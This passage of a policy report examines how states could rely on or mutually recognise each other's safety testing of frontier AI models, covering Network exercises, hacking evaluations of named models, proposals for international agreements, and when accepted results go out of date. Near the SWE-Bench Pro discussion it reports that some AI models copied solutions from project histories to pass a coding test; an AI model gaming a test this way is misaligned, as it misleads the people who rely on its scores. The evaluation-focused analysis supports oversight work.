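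| African teams | African teams, partly through a provider's credits in one case | Sunbird AI, SAfriSenti and Lelapa AI | High for the first two, partial for Lelapa |

No team that controlled only the design got beyond partial independence. This is partly true by definition, because the researchers count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, and they acknowledge the overlap.

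The two projects rated "high" were also much easier than testing a frontier model. Sunbird, in Uganda, studied how much recorded speech a speech-recognition model needs, using about 20 hours of computing on grant-funded graphics processors. SAfriSenti's South African researchers classified the sentiment of tweets with the help of volunteers. Both projects are good evidence that a local team can do useful work cheaply. But when the African research community Masakhane tested leading closed models for its Uhura benchmark, it relied on free credits from OpenAI, and several co-authors worked there. Adan and colleagues rated that project's independence as partial.

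They then coded what each institute did in the Network's three joint exercises. This gave 29 records, one per institute per exercise, since the US missed the third. Seven of them are blank because the report on the pilot names only its three leaders. The remaining 22 break down like this:

| Role in the design | Ran models | No record of running models |
|---|---|---|
| Led, or designed new parts | 12 | 2 |
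| Only translated, graded answers, or helped with analysis or discussion | 1 | 7 |

All the institutes that designed tests also ran models, except France in February 2025 and Kenya in July 2025. Kenya wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the grading guides. In seven of the 22 records, including both of Kenya's, the institute worked with results that another institute had produced. In all 13 records where the institute ran models, it had direct access. The form of access is unknown for the other two.

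The number of authors credited to a country or office is a poor guide to whether it could repeat a test. Kenya had about four credited authors on each of the two later reports. On the July report, Canada had about nine and the EU AI Office about four, but the EU AI Office ran models and Canada is not recorded as having done so. The researchers estimated these numbers from the order of the names.

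Canada's role is also hard to explain by poverty alone, since it is a rich country and there is no record that it ran a model in any of the exercises. Canada and Kenya may both have preferred to work on languages, but the published documents don't show whether this was a choice or a constraint. The documents may also describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. Having one institute run the tests in every language also has the practical advantage of keeping the settings the same.

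The study suggests that a state can get its own concerns tested and its staff trained by joining an exercise, but should not assume that it will be able to repeat the test by itself. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but there is no public record of it having dedicated computing.

### The case for relying on someone else's tests

Skilled people and computing power are scarce. Segun and colleagues cite an index that found evidence of activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of 41 African countries, and an estimate that Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers. A new team would take years to match UK AISI. Without UK AISI's report on Claude Mythos Preview, most governments would have had only Anthropic's own account of the model.

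Another, less obvious argument for reliance is that a small state often can't do much with a more precise result. If Ghana has no way to stop a release, it may respond the same way whether a model completes 30% or 40% of the simulated attacks. Anton Leicht, whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, argues that countries without frontier developers have little hope of constraining the developers and should concentrate on how people use the models. On that view, Ghana should accept the foreign score and spend its money on protecting hospitals.

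The most immediate risk of relying on a foreign institute is that it may stop providing information, as when UK AISI had to do without Mythos 5.1 and CAISI stopped publishing its research. A country that relied on either institute had no say in these events.

Foreign tests may also miss what matters locally. In the July 2025 exercise, automatic graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and no Indian institute took part. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* argues that the institutes were built to monitor frontier models and leave out the AI systems already in use in poorer countries. This is somewhat overstated, since the Network has tested for fraud and data leaks. But a regulator could not learn from any of its joint exercises whether a bank's credit-scoring software rejects people who work in the informal economy.

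Another complaint is that states without their own testers have no say over thresholds. These states could do more about this themselves, since they can apply their own thresholds to foreign test data. But Schwab and colleagues found that most provisions on safety testing specify no threshold, benchmark or definition of failure.

Reliance may also erode local expertise, because a finance ministry may see no reason to pay for testers while the British government publishes results for free. There is little direct evidence on whether this happens, but buying computers would probably not be enough to prevent it. The Spanish-led study of fetal scans ran on a single ordinary graphics card, so the hospitals in five African countries were not kept out of the analysis by a lack of expensive hardware. Adan and colleagues attribute their exclusion to a lack of expertise, institutional capacity and authority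 over the evaluation.

### Should states have a right to take part?

Adan and colleagues argue that countries taking part in joint tests should get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the exercise, including its scoring. They also want written access terms that last several years, and freedom for participants to publish separately and reuse the tests they helped build. Their proposals rest on the view that people exposed to a risk should help decide what counts as harm.

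Some governments have endorsed a weaker version. The presidents of Kenya and South Africa signed the September 2026 call, which asks that countries in all regions have access to "trusted evaluation", according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. Such access could mean running tests or only receiving the results. The World Internet Conference also wants evaluation tools and standard methods to be available to more countries. This would help those countries but would not give them authority over any particular test.

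The main objection to giving every state a general right of access to unreleased models is the risk of leaks and delay. Even UK AISI has no such legal right, so a general one seems out of reach for now. A narrower right looks much more achievable. It would let a state submit tasks to a joint exercise, see the transcripts for those tasks, challenge the scoring and publish its own analysis. For open-weight models, the institutes running the exercise could grant this right without asking a developer.

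### A procedure, applied to Ghana

The report that UK AISI and CAISI published in July 2026 on Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, is a good practice case. Ghana is not a member of the Network, but its Cyber Security Authority oversees the country's critical computer systems. Ghana doesn't need permission to test a downloaded copy of the model, and it can't stop criminals from using one. The decision below is invented, but the institutes' results are real.

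1. **Write down the local question.** "Is Kimi K3 safe?" is too vague for any test to answer. A better question is whether the authority should require banks, hospitals and utilities to strengthen their networks because criminals can use this model. The authority should also decide beforehand what would make it act, for example a single complete takeover of a realistic network. If it were worried about election interference instead, it would need a different report.

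2. **Read the foreign report for scope.** The institutes tested hacking. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack on a company network in 1 of 10 attempts, but never achieved the most serious kind of exploit. The authority should also note the limits that the institutes disclosed, such as having run only some of their tests.

3. **List what it leaves untested.** The simulated attacker started inside a network that nobody was defending. The result therefore doesn't show how easily a criminal could get into a Ghanaian network, for instance by tricking an employee with a message in Twi. It doesn't show how many Ghanaian networks are as weak as the simulated one either. The institutes also tested the model before anyone could download and modify it.

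4. **Run a small local supplement.** Ghana doesn't need to repeat the hacking test. The authority could inspect 30 networks chosen at random from smaller banks, clinics and utilities. If 12 were as poorly defended as the simulation, the true share would probably be between 23% and 59%, which is precise enough to justify action. If none were, the share could still be about one in ten. Researchers at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology, some of whom co-wrote the African agenda, could have the model write 50 phishing messages in Twi and 50 in English. Native speakers would judge them alongside messages written by people, without knowing which were which. The team should count refusals separately, since someone with a downloaded copy can remove the safeguards.

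5. **Record the reasons.** The authority might write: "We accept the institutes' data on hacking. They did not assess the risk to Ghana, so that judgement is ours. One success in ten is enough for us to act, because criminals can try many networks. We will require monitoring on critical networks within six months." It should attach the results of the inspections and say who disagreed. If the true success rate is 10%, an attacker who tries 20 similar networks has about an 88% chance of taking over at least one. The authority should note that this rate is very uncertain.

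6. **Set a review date.** Six months would be reasonable, or sooner if an institute publishes a fuller test or criminals start sharing a modified version. The record should name the official responsible for the review and keep the monitoring requirement in force until it is finished.

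## Choosing an arrangement between states

The Ghanaian authority in that example could use the British and American results without asking anyone, but neither institute had promised it further results or had to answer its questions. Before the next model arrives, a state that wants more certainty has to agree with other states on whose work they will accept. Proposals for such agreements differ mainly in what states would accept from one another, ranging from a single test result to a whole system of regulation.

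### What the proposals would have states accept

The proposal nearest to mutual recognition concerns the EU AI Office and UK AISI. In a March 2025 brief published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Thurnherr and colleagues describe four levels at which the two bodies could work together. In collaboration, they solve a problem jointly. In coordination, each adapts its work to the other's. In communication, they exchange information without expecting each other to act on it. In separation, they work alone. The brief's table of ideas lists recognising each other's evaluation results under collaboration. The recognition of risk measurements described earlier comes under coordination.

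The brief favours collaboration when a problem is urgent, when neither body could solve it alone, or when little of the information is sensitive. Collaboration also suits work that has little need for a second opinion, for example where there is already good evidence on how to do it. Pre-release tests on national security threats belong under separation, since each extra reader could leak the results. By those criteria, recognition would work best for well-understood tests of released models. It would help least with tests of a new model's hacking ability, which regulators most want to know about.

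When the brief appeared, UK AISI had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office had evaluated none, so only UK AISI would have had results for the other to recognise. The Office has since run models in the Network's hacking exercise. The brief suggests starting with a memorandum of understanding, but it doesn't explain what should happen if one body doubts the other's result. States outside the arrangement would lose nothing, and other regions could copy it.

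A more cautious arrangement is to share information in tiers. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considers what the two institutes closest to the leading developers should send to the rest of the Network. The tier depends on whether the information contains a company's secrets, and whether a leak could help someone build a more capable model or misuse one. Evaluation standards and testing software are safe on both counts, so every member would receive them. The institutes would decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods, and pre-release test results once the model is released. The most sensitive material, which includes pre-release test results until the model is released, would be kept from the Network, but the institutes could share it with a trusted ally.

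Sharing a result with fewer members lowers the risk of a leak. If, for illustration, each recipient had a 2% chance of leaking it, sharing it with one ally would carry a 2% risk, and sharing it with all nine other members would carry a risk of about 17%. However, a regulator who must decide before release needs the top-tier results, which most members would get after the decision, if at all. Tiered sharing is therefore a way to exchange information, and it could support recognition only among the few allies who see everything.

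Institutes could also agree on methods. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups that might write standards together. The 11 original signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, including the US, Britain, Japan and the EU, would have plenty of expertise and could respond quickly to new developments, but their standards would have little legitimacy elsewhere. A group built around the US and China would have as much expertise and be somewhat slower and more legitimate. The ISO and IEC committee on AI, with its broad membership, would have the most legitimacy but less expertise, and it would be slow for a field like AI testing because ISO and IEC typically revise their standards every five years.

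The paper proposes that the like-minded group write safety thresholds, because thresholds reflect a country's values and appetite for risk. States outside the group could adopt the standards but would have no part in writing them. Thurnherr and colleagues would leave thresholds to each government. The difference matters a lot for recognition, because two states that share a threshold and accept the same data will usually reach the same conclusion.

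Certifying whole countries is more ambitious. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify states whose regulation of AI met agreed standards. Other states could then refuse to import goods made using AI from uncertified states. In a similar system for aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration rates other countries' aviation authorities, and airlines from a country whose authority fails can't open new routes to the US.

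Belfield (2024) proposes a related design in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An International AI Agency, modelled on the UN's nuclear inspectorate, would monitor national rules. Under a second agreement, states without certified rules could not import the most advanced chips. Belfield argues that governments can realistically withhold these chips because training a frontier model takes vast numbers of them and very few companies can make them. The agency would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, which would give states another reason to join. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, and concedes that the case for them would be much weaker if progress stopped depending on computing power.

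Under certification, B would accept the decisions of A's regulator, including future ones. This would save B the most work, but a mistake in certifying A could affect every model A cleared. A chip ban would put little pressure on a country that only uses models running in data centres abroad.

An international body could instead check whether states had kept particular promises. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) explore this for two governments that are unlikely to take each other's word. They look at how to turn broad goals into checkable claims and at approaches to checking them based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and they note that the mechanisms vary in maturity. If China promised to test every large model before release, an inspector might be able to confirm that the tests had taken place, but the other government would still need to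 know whether the tests were any good.

| Design | What states would accept | Who would decide | States outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office and UK AISI | Each other's evaluation results and risk measurements | The two bodies | Unaffected, and free to copy it |
| Tiered sharing | Nothing formally; they would receive information | The institute that holds the information | See only what the institutes publish |
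| Common standards | A way of testing, and perhaps a threshold | The group that writes them | Can adopt standards they had no say in |
| Certified jurisdictions | Another state's whole system of regulation | An international agency | Lose access to advanced chips or to export markets |
| Verification body | Evidence that a state has kept a promise | Inspectors the states agree on | Depends on the treaty |

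### What governments have agreed so far

None of the three main texts that governments announced in autumn 2026 contains a promise to accept another state's test results.

The UK-Canada partnership of 13 October is the most practical of the three. It renews a 2024 agreement between the two countries' institutes. It includes regular exchanges and possible coordinated evaluations, and the governments will also use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports and explore staff exchanges, according to the Cabinet Office. In Thurnherr and colleagues' terms, most of this is communication, with some coordination on standards. The word "recognition" in the text refers to security practices.

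The partnership could still make later recognition easier. A Canadian official who has spent six months at UK AISI could judge a British report much better than one who has only read it. The two governments can also share secret results, which the tiered proposal reserves for trusted allies.

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), launched on 21 September, has support from far more governments but creates no obligations. Its first 22 signatories come from 20 countries and the European Commission. They call for independent evaluation as well as the mandatory testing and common standards mentioned earlier, and want UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

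That institution would resemble Belfield's agency without the control over chips. The signatories did not say whose tests would count, or whether the institution's verification would count under national law. If they all made testing mandatory at home, a developer could face 20 new testing duties, and recognition would become much more useful than it is now.

Five of the Network's ten members were among the first signatories: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU, through the Commission's president. According to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the US, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent at the launch. The US and British institutes have the most experience of testing frontier models.

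The Paris Declaration of 9 November goes into the most detail about evaluations. Its signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by common technical standards and tools. The planned repository of non-sensitive findings could include risk assessments in a standard format, stress-test results and the methods testers used. The signatories say, in the text published by the Government of the Netherlands, that the Network can help make results "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions".

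If a common format required the number of attempts and the number of successes, State B in the earlier example could have looked up both figures it needed. However, the declaration's evaluations are to focus on cyber attacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. Many findings on these subjects are sensitive, so the repository may contain little of the information that foreign regulators need most.

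The declaration comes fairly close to recognition in one clause, where the signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". A national authority could recognise a standard written abroad, but it would have no duty to do so, and the clause does not cover test results. The developers who signed also agree to support independent evaluation where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them considerable room to refuse.

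It isn't clear which governments signed the declaration. The Dutch government's page lists nine: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Canada's list has only six, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, according to NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı* (2026). The Dutch list matches the governments whose leaders took part in the meeting, as reported in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), so it may show who attended rather than who signed. Japan has said publicly that it did not join. An official who wants to cite the declaration as a British commitment should first check with the British government that it signed.

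The French presidency's communiqué included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. His objection is fair if the aim is to restrain developers, but a shared format could work without a regulator as long as the institutes used it.

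### Why Washington and Tokyo have held back

The US administration opposes international regulation of AI on principle. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the US rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

The United States has since turned down a much smaller arrangement. In autumn 2026 France, which was chairing the G7 group of wealthy democracies, proposed a high-level group to test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. Anne Le Hénanff, France's digital minister, told the French Senate that Washington wanted to follow its own approach and would not join a statement with the other six members. Washington asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment. A White House official called the proposal vague and worried about unnecessary bureaucracy, according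 to UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), which relays a report by Politico Europe. France planned to raise the proposal again in December.

A narrow agreement between two institutes might avoid the objections to this particular group, which are vagueness and bureaucracy. The US published joint findings with Britain in July on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, but an agreement that let foreign governments act on findings about American models would conflict with CAISI's duty to resist foreign regulation. The dispute over UK AISI's access also suggests that the White House wants to decide who tests American models, and when.

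Japan's position is milder. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the Paris meeting that Japan shared the goal of making frontier AI safe, but that there could be various approaches, including to oversight. Her chief cabinet secretary said the next day that Japan should not prejudge any approach at this stage, according to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026). Takaichi also offered closer cooperation on risk assessment and information sharing, using the expertise of Japan's institute.

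This view still allows countries to accept each other's test results as data. Japan could accept the result of a British test of a model's hacking ability and apply its own rules to it, and the two countries could go on overseeing developers quite differently. Certification would be much harder for Japan to accept, because an outside agency would have to decide whether Japanese oversight was good enough.

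### What supporters hope to gain

Mutual recognition would save developers from duplicate tests. Thurnherr argues that when institutes agree on methods and standards, developers can also put their effort into safety measures instead of working out what each country requires. Testers are scarce, and recognition would free them to run other tests.

Suppose two institutes each have time for one test, and each test catches 80% of the models with the dangerous ability it looks for. There are 100 models with dangerous hacking ability and 100 others with dangerous knowledge of biology. If both institutes test for hacking, they catch at most about 96 models. If they split the two subjects and accept each other's results, they catch 160.

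Thurnherr and colleagues make a similar case for specialisation. They suggest that the EU and Britain set clear policies on who evaluates which systems, and that the AI Office could use UK AISI's work on chemical and biological risks. They add that if one side's results reflect its own political priorities or apply only in its own jurisdiction, the other side gains much less from specialising.

Supporters also hope that recognition would press countries with weak testing institutes to improve them. If a group of states accepted results only from institutes that met its standard, developers in a country whose institute fell short would need a second test abroad. Aviation offers some evidence that this kind of pressure works. India lost its top American safety rating in January 2014, hired more safety inspectors, and regained the rating in April 2015.

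That kind of pressure requires a settled standard and something valuable to withhold. Aviation had international safety rules and profitable routes. AI has no comparable standard yet, and hardly any country has a testing requirement that a better institute could help its developers meet. Pressure could also fall on the wrong countries, because a state might fail certification when it can't afford a regulator, and losing access to chips would make it harder to afford one.

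### Losing control, and choosing the easiest tester

Opponents' first worry is sovereignty. Recognition leaves ministers to answer for foreign mistakes, and it can weaken the expertise a state needs to disagree with a foreign result. Thurnherr warns of a related lock-in effect, where an institute that has shared its strategy with many partners finds that strategy harder to correct later.

How much control a state could lose depends on how much it has now. The US has most of the leading developers, export controls and its own institute, so it would give up substantial control by accepting foreign decisions. Ghana has little influence over frontier models, so a club that gave it a vote on test methods would probably increase its control, even if it also had to accept other members' results. This may partly explain why smaller countries are better represented than the US among the signatories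 of the autumn's declarations.

The second worry is that developers would take their models to the most lenient tester in the club. Thurnherr describes a "race to the bottom" in which developers move to the countries with the weakest standards. Mutual recognition would let them seek out lenient testing without moving.

In a hypothetical club of five institutes, four miss a certain dangerous ability 20% of the time and the fifth misses it 50% of the time. If developers may choose which institute tests them, and all pick the fifth, the club's miss rate is 50%, even though the average among its members is 26%. Developers could have honest reasons for this choice, because the institute that misses the most may also be the quickest and cheapest.

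The club could take the choice of tester away from developers. Assigning testers by lot would bring the expected miss rate down to 26%, and excluding the fifth institute would bring it down to 20%. Thurnherr and colleagues' proposal to settle who evaluates which systems would have the same effect, although its purpose is to avoid duplication. The club could also let a warning from any member prompt the others to look again, while allowing only the assigned institute to clear a model. Members would have to guard against politically motivated warnings about a rival's models.

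Tester-shopping is mostly a future problem. Very few institutes can test an unreleased frontier model thoroughly, and the developer's home government may decide which of them gets access. The problem would become serious if a club grew quickly and admitted institutes for their governments' diplomatic ties rather than their skill.

### When two institutes make the same mistake

The third worry would remain even if every tester were honest and equally good. Suppose 100 models have a certain dangerous ability, and A's test misses it 20% of the time. If B recognises A's results, both countries clear 20 dangerous models.

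If B runs its own equally good test, and its mistakes are independent of A's, B catches 16 of those 20 models. The other four, or 4% of the total, pass both tests. This drop in missed models is the best argument against recognition.

The mistakes may not be independent, though. If both institutes used the same public tasks, for instance, a model that got past A would be more likely than average to get past B.

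Suppose that half of each test's 20 misses have a common cause, so the same ten models get past both tests. Each test also misses ten of the remaining 90 models, or one in nine, and these misses are unrelated. Both tests will therefore miss about one in 81 of those 90 models, which is roughly one more. In total, about 11 models get past both tests, so B's test catches about nine of the 20 that A's test missed.

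| Misses with a common cause, out of each test's 20 | Dangerous models that get past both tests, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 7 |
| 10 | 11 |
| 15 | 15 |
| 20 | 20 |

The real figure for two institutes is probably between the extremes, but nobody has published a good estimate. The institutes could estimate it by having both teams test the same models with known hidden abilities and counting how often both failed on the same model. B would learn more about the value of its own test from that count than from either team's overall score.

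This table leaves out the safe models that a second test would wrongly restrict. Suppose each test wrongly flags 10% of safe models, again independently, and B restricts any model that either test flags. B would then restrict 19% of safe models, instead of 10% with one test.

Instead of running separate tests, A and B could pool their money and run a better one. Suppose the joint test misses ten dangerous models out of 100, while each separate test misses 20. If five of each separate test's misses came from a shared weakness, about seven models would get past both tests, including two by chance, so the separate tests would be better. If ten came from a shared weakness, about 11 models would get past both, and the joint test would be slightly better. The joint test is better once the shared weakness accounts for about nine or more of each test's misses.

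Whether more money would halve the misses depends on why they happen. If the testers run out of time or computing power, a bigger budget should help a lot. In UK AISI's longer simulated attacks, for example, models kept improving as the budget grew. But if the testers have made a wrong assumption about how criminals would use the model, the same team may repeat the mistake even with more money. In that case B should pay for a different team.

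Thurnherr makes the same objection in general terms, warning that too much sharing could create a research "monoculture", and says that several institutes should scrutinise some results and methods. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that the EU and Britain deliberately duplicate their interpretation of evaluations when the methods are uncertain, so even people who favour closer cooperation would keep some repetition. Most methods for testing frontier models are still uncertain, so the case for duplication may apply to most of the important cases for now.

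If common standards require every institute to run the same tasks with the same tools, B can compare the results more easily, but the institutes will share more of their mistakes. States can avoid much of this problem by standardising what testers report before they standardise how they test. The common format in the Paris Declaration would standardise reporting, and its plan for common tools and methods could eventually standardise testing.

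### Two states, a small club or a wide body

A bilateral deal makes most sense when two governments already exchange secrets and each has something the other needs. Britain and Canada meet the first condition but don't clearly meet the second, because Britain has no legal requirement to test frontier models and so nothing for a Canadian result to satisfy. Britain and the EU meet the second condition but not the first. The EU has legal duties and the power to demand access to models on its market, and Britain has experienced testers, but they would have to work out how to share sensitive results. An agreement covering one kind of test, such as tests of hacking ability, would be a sensible start.

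Two states can also agree on details that a larger group would argue about for years, and either can leave without breaking up a larger system. But the Network's ten members would need 45 bilateral deals to cover every pair, and a developer would have to track the conditions of each one.

A small club is better when at least three or four members can run a good test themselves. They can then divide the work, assign testers so that developers can't choose their own, and occasionally give the same model to two institutes that use different methods. The members need similar security rules, but they don't need the same thresholds if they accept only each other's test data. They also need an admission test based on skill and must be willing to turn down an ally that fails it.

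France's proposed G7 group could grow into something like this, with or without the US. Japan could probably join if the club exchanged only data, given what Takaichi said about oversight. Without the US, the club would have several capable institutes but not the home government of most leading developers. It would depend on those developers' consent, or on laws that apply once a model is on sale, and might get results too late to affect a release.

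A body with many member states is best for handling matters that involve few secrets and benefit from wide participation, such as common terms, a reporting format, definitions of incidents, and training for new institutes. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and wants to use the position to promote international standards, which seems realistic for a group that size. Members would find it much harder to accept each other's risk conclusions, because they would range from close allies to rivals and some would have no testers.

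A scheme that certifies jurisdictions also needs wide membership, since a country left out could become a refuge for developers. It is practical only once states agree on what makes a good regulatory system and can inspect one another's systems. Belfield's version would need American support too, because it builds on existing chip export controls.

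## Keeping recognition valid when the model, the test or the tester changes

Whatever arrangement two states choose, the results they accept will go out of date. A developer can change a frontier model within weeks and keep its name, whereas a toxicity study from the 1990s can still be good evidence because the chemical hasn't changed. The test may also turn out to be faulty, or the institute that ran it may lose its access or independence.

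Tests also become outdated quickly because models are improving so fast. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the institute's November 2025 estimate that the length of hacking tasks the leading models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. At that rate, the tasks become about 2.4 times as long in six months and almost six times as long in a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even this faster trend. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, so those tasks could not measure the limit of its ability.

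### When the model changes

UK AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at the simulated attack on a company network. In May it reported that a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development, succeeded in 6 of 10. The newer version also completed the industrial simulation, which the earlier one had failed, in 3 of 10 attempts. As UK AISI pointed out, a notable jump in capability doesn't always require a new model release.

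Epoch AI also distinguishes two versions of Mythos Preview, an early internal one and a much stronger one from April. Anthropic gave the stronger version to participants in its project to secure critical software. A state that accepted the first British report as evidence about "Claude Mythos Preview" may therefore have accepted a test of a weaker model than the one in use.

The rise from three successes to six could easily be chance if taken by itself, since Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.37. The industrial simulation adds some evidence. If the earlier version also had ten attempts at it and failed them all, an exact test that combines the two simulations gives a p-value of about 0.07. Together with Epoch AI's benchmarks, the simulation results make a real improvement likely, but its size is very uncertain.

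State B doesn't need proof of a change before it asks for more testing. Suppose A and B agree that A will run the company attack ten times after each update, and that five or more successes will lead to a full reassessment. If the model's success rate is still 30%, they will order an unnecessary reassessment about 15% of the time. If the rate has risen to 60%, they will order one about 83% of the time. Requiring six successes would lead to an unnecessary reassessment only about 5% of the time, but it would catch the rise to 60% only about 63% of the time.

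They also have to agree on which events require those ten runs. A new version name is the easiest trigger to write down, but developers decide what counts as a new version. New tools or a larger computing budget can make an unchanged model more dangerous. Removing safeguards matters much more if A tested the model with them on than if A measured its ability without them. Retesting after a set time is crude, but it catches unreported changes and the effects of new techniques for improving an old model's performance.

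The EU's Code of Practice (Samwald and colleagues) uses most of these. It requires light tests at points that the developer defines by time, training compute, user access or tools, and a worrying result can lead to a full assessment. The developer must also repeat the full assessment if it has reason to think its case for the model's safety has been seriously weakened, for example by further training, a serious incident or a discovery that undermines the original tests. If the cause is a change the developer made deliberately, it must finish the assessment before releasing the changed model. It must also update its report on its most capable models every six months, with exceptions such as a model whose abilities haven't changed.

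The Code also requires the developer to state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its safety case would stop holding, a rule that would work well in a recognition agreement. A's institute could do the same for its test results, so that B wouldn't have to guess when they stop being valid.

Developers' own frameworks have been less uniform. A comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an American non-profit, describes one framework under which the company re-approved its safeguards at least once a year and another that required automated tests before each covered deployment. Anthropic's 2024 policy was more specific, with triggers that included six months of accumulated fine-tuning. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that the frameworks also rely heavily on the companies' own capability thresholds. A model could cross B's threshold without coming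 near the developer's.

The frameworks also change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July. The original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. If B had accepted a risk conclusion that depended on the old commitment, it would have had reason to review that conclusion in February even if the model had not changed, but the policy change would not have affected the validity of any test data it had accepted.

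### When the test turns out to be wrong

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It fits a curve to the model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had made the curves too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

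The same correction generally raised another measure, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The formula gives this length as h × (1/4)^(1/β). For a model with a ten-hour time horizon, it is about 60 minutes if β is 0.6 and 38 minutes if β is 0.5.

Suppose B restricts models with a 50% horizon above ten hours, and METR had put a model at 12 hours. A 20% downward correction puts the model at 9.6 hours, so B no longer has grounds for the restriction. Another state that used the 80% measure might find that its figure had been too low and that it had cleared a model over its limit. A warning that "the scores were too high" would mislead that state, so testers should send corrected figures for every measure they reported.

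B would also have been wrong to treat 12 hours as a precise figure. METR says the confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions. Excluding the public tasks cut the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from just under 12 hours to a little over seven. In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), one of the original study's main authors had already warned that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

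OpenAI's experience with coding tests shows that a test's faults can emerge gradually. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended replacing that flawed test with SWE-Bench Pro, which also turned out to be flawed. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July. An automated filter had flagged 286 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed 200 of these, and human engineers confirmed 249, so OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

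Others had found problems too. Someone who had audited the whole set reported in *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. The auditor had raised this on the test's code repository but got no reply. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had dropped the test before OpenAI's audit because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

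B couldn't correct the scores with simple arithmetic. The best models passed 80.3% of the public tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, perhaps because some tests accepted incomplete work. Their score on the sound tasks could be anywhere from 72% to 100%. The test doesn't measure danger directly, but OpenAI says flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases.

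A tester whose results other states have recognised should therefore have a duty to warn them as soon as it has good reason to suspect an error that could change a decision. It can send the corrected scores later. It should keep a list of who relied on which result, so that it knows whom to warn. It should also pass on credible complaints from outsiders, since a regulator abroad is unlikely to see those posted in a code repository.

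Early warnings will sometimes be false alarms, and testers may keep quiet if they could lose their recognised status by admitting an error. The Code addresses a similar problem by stating that a developer's report of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A recognition agreement could give the same protection to testers who warn promptly, while treating concealment as a serious breach.

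### When the tester changes

An institute's later troubles don't necessarily spoil its earlier work.

| What changes | Results it already has | Results from now on |
|---|---|---|
| A developer or government cuts off access | Still good for the version tested, but the institute can't repeat them | None on closed models |
| Experienced staff leave | Still good if the records let someone else follow the work | Low scores are doubtful until the new team has shown its skill |
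| Officials or developers gain influence over findings | Good up to the date when the influence began, if B can find that out | Reassuring findings need a second check |
| The government cuts funding or stops publication | Still good, though there may be nobody left to correct them | Late, private or missing |

UK AISI's interrupted access in September 2026 belongs in the first row. The interruption did not make the institute's earlier reports less accurate, but B could not have counted on it to test the next American model or retest an old one. Even a tester in good standing may not have time to test every model. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its limited capacity may lead it to skip some releases.

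It is harder to tell when an institute lost its independence. B might hear of it only when someone resigns, months after officials first asked for changes to a report. The agreement should let B ask who approved each report and whether anyone outside the technical team altered its findings. B should ask questions after a change of government or director, but rejecting an institute's work on that ground alone would be unreasonable.

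### Clauses for an agreement

In the draft below, I assume that B accepts A's test data on hacking and draws its own conclusions about risk. The time limits are only suggestions.

1. Scope: B accepts A's results for the exact model version, safeguards, tools and computing budget in A's report. Another version with the same name is outside the agreement until A has checked it.
2. Expiry: B's acceptance ends six months after the test, or earlier if one of the conditions for retesting in A's report occurs. A can extend it by showing that the result still holds.
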